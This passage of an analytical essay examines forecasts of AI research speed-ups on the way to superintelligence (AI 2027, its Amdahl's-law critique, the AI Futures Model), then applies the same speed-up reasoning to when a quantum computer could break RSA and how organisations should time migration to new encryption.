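The forecasters estimated how long a fixed number of human researchers with fixed computing power would take to get from each milestone to the next. They also estimated a progress multiplier, the number of weeks it would take without AI to match one week of algorithmic progress with AI. "Without AI" here means without AI developed after 2024, so T_H in this forecast includes some help from older AI tools.

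| Gap | Human-only time, median and 80% range | Multiplier, start to end | Average speed-up | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to superhuman researcher | 3.4 years (0 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 10 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 64 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 590 | 0.16 years |

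The first gap has a 15% chance of taking no time, because the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise its median is 4 years. The average speed-ups are harmonic means, calculated on the assumption that the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each unit of progress. Dividing the human-only medians by these averages reproduces the published times.

The median dates are July 2027, November 2027 and April 2028. These dates put superintelligence about 1.1 years after the coder, although the three median gaps add up to only 0.8 years. The total is longer because each gap has some chance of being very long, and a single long gap delays the last milestone. The 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch expected slower progress, with medians of 0.55 years for the first gap and one year for the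 second.

The multipliers come from small surveys and a lot of judgement. For the superhuman researcher, one method multiplied many separate gains together to get 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high. They put more trust in two other methods, which gave 26 and 24.

The method that gave 26 starts by assuming that every researcher works 30 times faster. Each would then have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. From informal polls, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this would cut the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speed-up of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for the extra researchers and by 2.5, a factor from a survey of eight people, for making everyone as good as the best. They then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots.

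### Checking the takeoff forecast

The forecast drops the assumption of a constant speed-up, since the multiplier rises as AI improves. A speed-up below one is unlikely here, because a company could stop using a superhuman coder for any work it slowed down. But the simulation gives each multiplier a single value, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation.

If the first gap takes any time at all, its human-only time has an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. Dividing by a speed-up of 10 gives about 8 weeks to 12 months. If the speed-up is instead lognormal and as uncertain as the estimate of 26, which had a 90% range of 8 to 139, the range for the first gap widens to about 5 weeks to 21 months. The median stays the same, so using a single multiplier mainly understates the chances of a very fast or very slow transition.

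Fixed multipliers also can't depend on how hard the gap is. Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, could affect both the difficulty of the gap and the multiplier. If taste is hard to train into AI, humans would need longer to get from an AI coder to an AI researcher, and a coder without taste would help them less. The speed-up would then be smallest where the human time is longest, which increases the expected time and makes very late arrivals more likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland link the difficulty of the first gap to that of the second, but they don't link either to the multipliers.

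The average time to superintelligence is a poor summary of this forecast. The forecast gives a 10% chance that humans alone would need at least a million years to cross the last gap. Even at 590 times the human pace, a million years of work would take about 1,700 years, so this possibility alone adds about 170 years to the average. The median for the gap is two months. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the million-year figure is probably too high.

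They also point out that superintelligent AI might discover things that humans never could. T_H and the multiplier would then both be infinite. They say they aren't sure how to handle this. Infinity divided by infinity has no definite value, so a forecaster would have to estimate the time with AI directly.

### The bet against Amdahl's law

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, objects that speed-ups in the thousands are possible only if AI accelerates almost every detail of AI research. Besides running experiments, this work includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and many other activities. In the comments on the post, the critic imagines 200 such activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gives little help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays at human speed, and progress can't be more than 100 times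 faster.

The forecast is very sensitive to such a remainder. If 1% of the human work in every gap had to happen at human speed, the three median times would add up to about two years instead of 0.8. Nearly all the extra time would come from the last two gaps, where that 1% would take 0.19 and 0.95 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They argued that even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and AI didn't speed it up at all, AI with very good research taste could more than double the pace of progress, because each experiment would teach researchers more. This is the redesign argument again, in which AI changes the list of tasks. The critic answers that the argument works if progress is the product of two factors, but that better choices of experiment won't make up for every slow activity.

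A commenter pointed out a more basic problem with the objection. A superhuman AI researcher can, by definition, do everything the best human researcher does, 30 times faster. Even if AI were no better than humans at the critic's last 1% of the work, it would finish that work 30 times sooner, raising the limit from 100 to 3,000. The critic conceded that the objection had mostly rested on a misreading of the milestones, and agreed that the remaining disagreement was largely about how long the human-only times should be.

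This reply moves the difficulty from S to T_H. An AI that is bad at ten necessary activities isn't yet a superhuman researcher, so the gap before that milestone has to include the time needed to fix those weaknesses. The human-only estimate of 3.4 years for the first gap therefore matters more than it seems, and it rests largely on intuition. The critic suspects it is too short, because complex projects usually take longer than planners expect.

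The definition doesn't specify how much computing power experiments need. A researcher who thinks 30 times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish. The same commenter thought better taste and fewer mistakes could make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful, but he called this the important open question. He also thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long. These two errors would partly cancel, since only the ratio of T_H to S affects the date, but he still expected a somewhat slower takeoff.

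Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a related July 2026 report, which argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated the research.

### The AI Futures Model

On 31 December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a replacement, the AI Futures Model. Its counterpart to S is AI's uplift, meaning how many times faster research goes with AI. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an August post about the model, the full model calculates the uplift at the coding milestone from other quantities, such as the share of coding tasks that AI can automate, rather than taking it as an input.

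That share follows an S-shaped curve with a limit above 100%, so AI reaches full automation at a definite date. The forecasters chose this limit because they think it unrealistic that humans would always be better at some important coding tasks. The model therefore assumes that no part of coding stays at human speed forever. That is plausible for coding, but we can infer little from it about waiting for experiments.

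While full automation is still far off, the uplift minus one grows roughly exponentially. If the uplift is 1.5 today, it rises to 2, 3 and 5 as this difference doubles once, twice and three times. If it is 1.25 today, reaching 5 takes four doublings, so a small error in measuring today's uplift can shift the forecast by a whole doubling time.

According to the critique, AI 2027 estimates that the uplift in early 2025 was between 1.03 and 1.3. The latest estimates for Anthropic are higher, at least 1.5 according to the company and 1.9 according to METR. METR's figure covers all AI progress, whereas the uplift covers only algorithmic progress. If algorithms account for half of progress and the other half continued at its old pace, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.8 times as fast as before to produce a factor of 1.9.

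The forecasts have moved earlier as well. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. On 10 November, after the August update, AI Futures Project published another update under the headline "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which gives a date but no probability.

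A reply in the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* says that a solid trend in measured uplift would be much better evidence than the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. The speed-up model supports this, because uplift directly measures S. But many available estimates rely on people's beliefs about their own productivity, and METR's first trial showed that such beliefs can be very wrong.

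### When could a quantum computer break today's encryption?

Much of the internet's security depends on RSA, an encryption method that is safe as long as nobody can factor very large numbers. A large enough quantum computer could factor them with Shor's algorithm. Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies*, estimate when such a machine could exist. They divide the engineering into four channels that advance in parallel, and the time for each channel is

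τ = ln(F) / (A × r)

F is the factor by which the channel must still improve, and r is its yearly improvement, on a logarithmic scale, without extra help from AI. So ln(F)/r is the human time, and A, the acceleration from AI, is the speed-up. The machine needs all four channels, so the slowest one determines the date.

| Channel | Improvement needed | Ready without acceleration | Acceleration: low, central, high |
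|---|---|---|---|
| Number of logical qubits | 1,000-fold | 2032 | 1.0, 1.3, 2.0 |
| Errors per operation | 3-fold | 2029 | 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 |
| Efficiency of error correction | 3-fold | 2029 | 1.0, 1.4, 2.0 |
| Speed of finding errors | 60-fold | 2030 | 1.0, 1.3, 1.8 |

A logical qubit is a unit of quantum information spread over many physical qubits to protect it from errors. Machines have about one today, and breaking RSA takes about 1,400. At a growth rate of 1.1 per year, a thousandfold increase takes ln(1,000)/1.1, or 6.3 years from 2026 (about 2032). Acceleration of 1.3 cuts this to 4.8 years (about 2031), and acceleration of 2.0 cuts it to 3.1 years (about 2029).

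The last date requires AI to double the pace of work on logical qubits and also speed up the work on finding errors quickly by a factor of about 1.3. Without the second speed-up, the work on finding errors would still take 4.1 years and delay the machine until 2030.

Grover and colleagues say they calibrated the factors with published results. The rate for logical qubits comes from IBM's plan to reach about 2,000 by 2033. If IBM's engineers already assume they will have help from AI, multiplying this rate by A counts that help twice. For error correction, the evidence is a neural network that made about 6% fewer errors than the best slow method and about 30% fewer than the best method that works in real time. These are gains in accuracy at one moment, so turning them into a rate of progress 1.4 times as fast takes judgement.

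Grover and colleagues acknowledge that the number of logical qubits, which sets the date, has the least direct evidence of acceleration of any channel. They also say that a factor should stay at 1 if nobody has measured a speed-up for its channel. Read strictly, that rule gives a forecast of 2032.

The three dates are scenarios, not a fitted distribution. Grover and colleagues give no probabilities for the low, central and high factors, so nobody can read 2029 as, say, the 10% date. Their Monte Carlo simulation samples the inputs of a different model in the same paper. Without advanced AI, it gives a 95% chance that a machine could break RSA by 2035. They say the simulation adds no evidence and only carries through the uncertainty they assumed. By comparison, a 2025 survey put the chance of a dangerous quantum computer within a decade at 39%.

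The forecast keeps S at or above one by setting the lowest factor to 1.0. Each factor is constant and applies to all the work in its channel, so the model includes no fixed time for building or testing the machine. It treats the channels as separate, although better error correction would also reduce the number of qubits needed. All five researchers declare ties to EnQuanta, a company that sells encryption products designed to resist quantum computers. An early date would help the company's sales, so the inputs that produce one deserve close scrutiny.

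### AI and the size of the target

AI may bring the date forward more by shrinking F than by raising A. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers cut the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA from about 20 million to under one million, mostly through better algorithms and error correction. In the formula, halving the logical qubits needed saves about 0.6 years each time, until the work on finding errors becomes the slowest channel.

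Ostrovsky (2026), in the TIME article *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*, reports a possible example of AI speeding up a breakthrough. Researchers at the start-up Oratomic found a way to encode a logical qubit in about three atoms, where earlier methods could need 100 to 1,000. At first, their key algorithms performed about 1,000 times worse than needed. One of the researchers, Robert Huang, then used OpenEvolve, a tool in which language models propose and refine many variations of a program. The team calls AI "instrumental" to the result.

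Huang thinks that without AI, the team would probably have tried a few ideas and concluded that the approach was impossible. If so, T_H for this step was much longer than the time the step took with AI, but nobody can observe how much longer. AI didn't remove all the work in the step, since the team still spent months checking the algorithm. John Preskill, another of the researchers, says that humans still drove the research by asking the right questions.

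This is testimony about one success, from people whose company aims to build quantum computers. When Ostrovsky wrote, the paper had not been peer reviewed, and Jeff Thompson, who runs a rival company, called many of its assumptions untested. The result also applies only to machines that use atoms as qubits. The testimony is good evidence that AI can help to shrink the target, but we can't infer the value of A for the whole project from it.

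### Mosca's inequality

People who protect data have to act before the quantum computer exists, because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and decrypt it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the number of years needed to move to new encryption, and Z the number of years until the quantum computer arrives. Data are exposed if

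X + Y > Z

In the speed-up model, Z is the accelerated time T_A, so the probability of exposure is P(T_A < X + Y). This is the chance that the breakthrough comes before a particular date, and the formula doesn't include the expected time.

How much the speed-up matters depends on how long the data must stay secret (X) and how long migration takes (Y). Grover and colleagues give secrecy times of about 5 to 10 years for payment data and 25 to 50 years or more for health records. Migration takes up to about two years for payments and two to five for health records. Suppose a payment company needs five years of secrecy and one year to migrate. The total of six years is just under the 6.3 years in the forecast without acceleration, but longer than the 4.8 years at a speed-up factor of 1.3. A hospital that needs 25 years of secrecy and two years to migrate is exposed in all three scenarios, so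 it should start migrating now whether or not it expects AI to speed up progress.

The secrecy time X mostly doesn't matter for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, because an attacker can't go back and impersonate someone in a conversation that has already ended. Migration just has to finish before the machine arrives. A government body that needs five years to migrate would finish in time without acceleration, but a few months late at a speed-up factor of 1.3.

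### Planning by the mean or by the early tail

Grover and colleagues argue that any statistically significant chance of exposure makes it rational to migrate now. This is too strong, since a tiny chance may not justify the cost. Suppose that migrating now costs C more than migrating later, and that it prevents a loss of L if the breakthrough comes within X + Y years. Migrating now is worth it on average if

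P(T_A < X + Y) × L > C

If the loss is 20 times the extra cost, the planner should migrate now when the probability is above 5%.

In the running example, take a planner for whom X + Y is three years. The expected time to the breakthrough is 14.1 years. A single speed-up of 1.69 gives the same expected time, but a planner who used it would put the chance of exposure at 1.1% and wait. The full distribution of S gives 7.5%, so the planner should migrate now. If a fifth of the work can't be sped up, the chance falls to 2.0% and the planner should wait, although the expected time rises only to 16.1 years. The decision depends on large speed-ups and fixed work, which have little effect on the expected time.

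A planner should look at the early tail when an early breakthrough would do serious harm and preparation takes years. The mean is better for estimating a cost that builds up evenly until the breakthrough. For example, a company that spends $1 million a year on a temporary fix until then should expect to spend about $14.1 million.

Large organisations are already planning for early dates. Google and the internet security company Cloudflare have set 2029 as their deadline to prepare, while the US standards agency NIST has set 2035.

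### The cost of preparing too early

Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues for planning across the whole distribution when the breakthrough is transformative AI. Its example is Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. He puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on later ones. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

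The essay recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for transformative AI to arrive early than the probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for that case. But it warns that people who already work on AI risk may have gone further and bet on early arrival. Such a bet sacrifices work that takes years to have much effect, such as training students, founding a research field or building an organisation. A new book, for example, needs about five years. The essay puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book has roughly a four in five chance of being in time.

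If people take an early warning of "2027" as a firm prediction and no breakthrough comes by the end of that year, they may ignore later warnings, even though the forecasters always gave later dates a large probability. Plans that depend on today's politicians, companies and technology are also less useful if the breakthrough takes ten years.

Switching to new encryption early costs money and risks choosing the wrong replacement. Moody's estimates that migration may take about 2.5% of companies' IT budgets. Most of the new methods rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows how to break these methods, but if someone found a way, companies that had already switched would have to switch again. Grover and colleagues therefore recommend systems that make the encryption method easy to replace, and hybrid encryption that combines an old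 method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. EnQuanta sells products of this kind, but the argument for being able to change methods holds whether the quantum computer arrives in 2029 or 2045.
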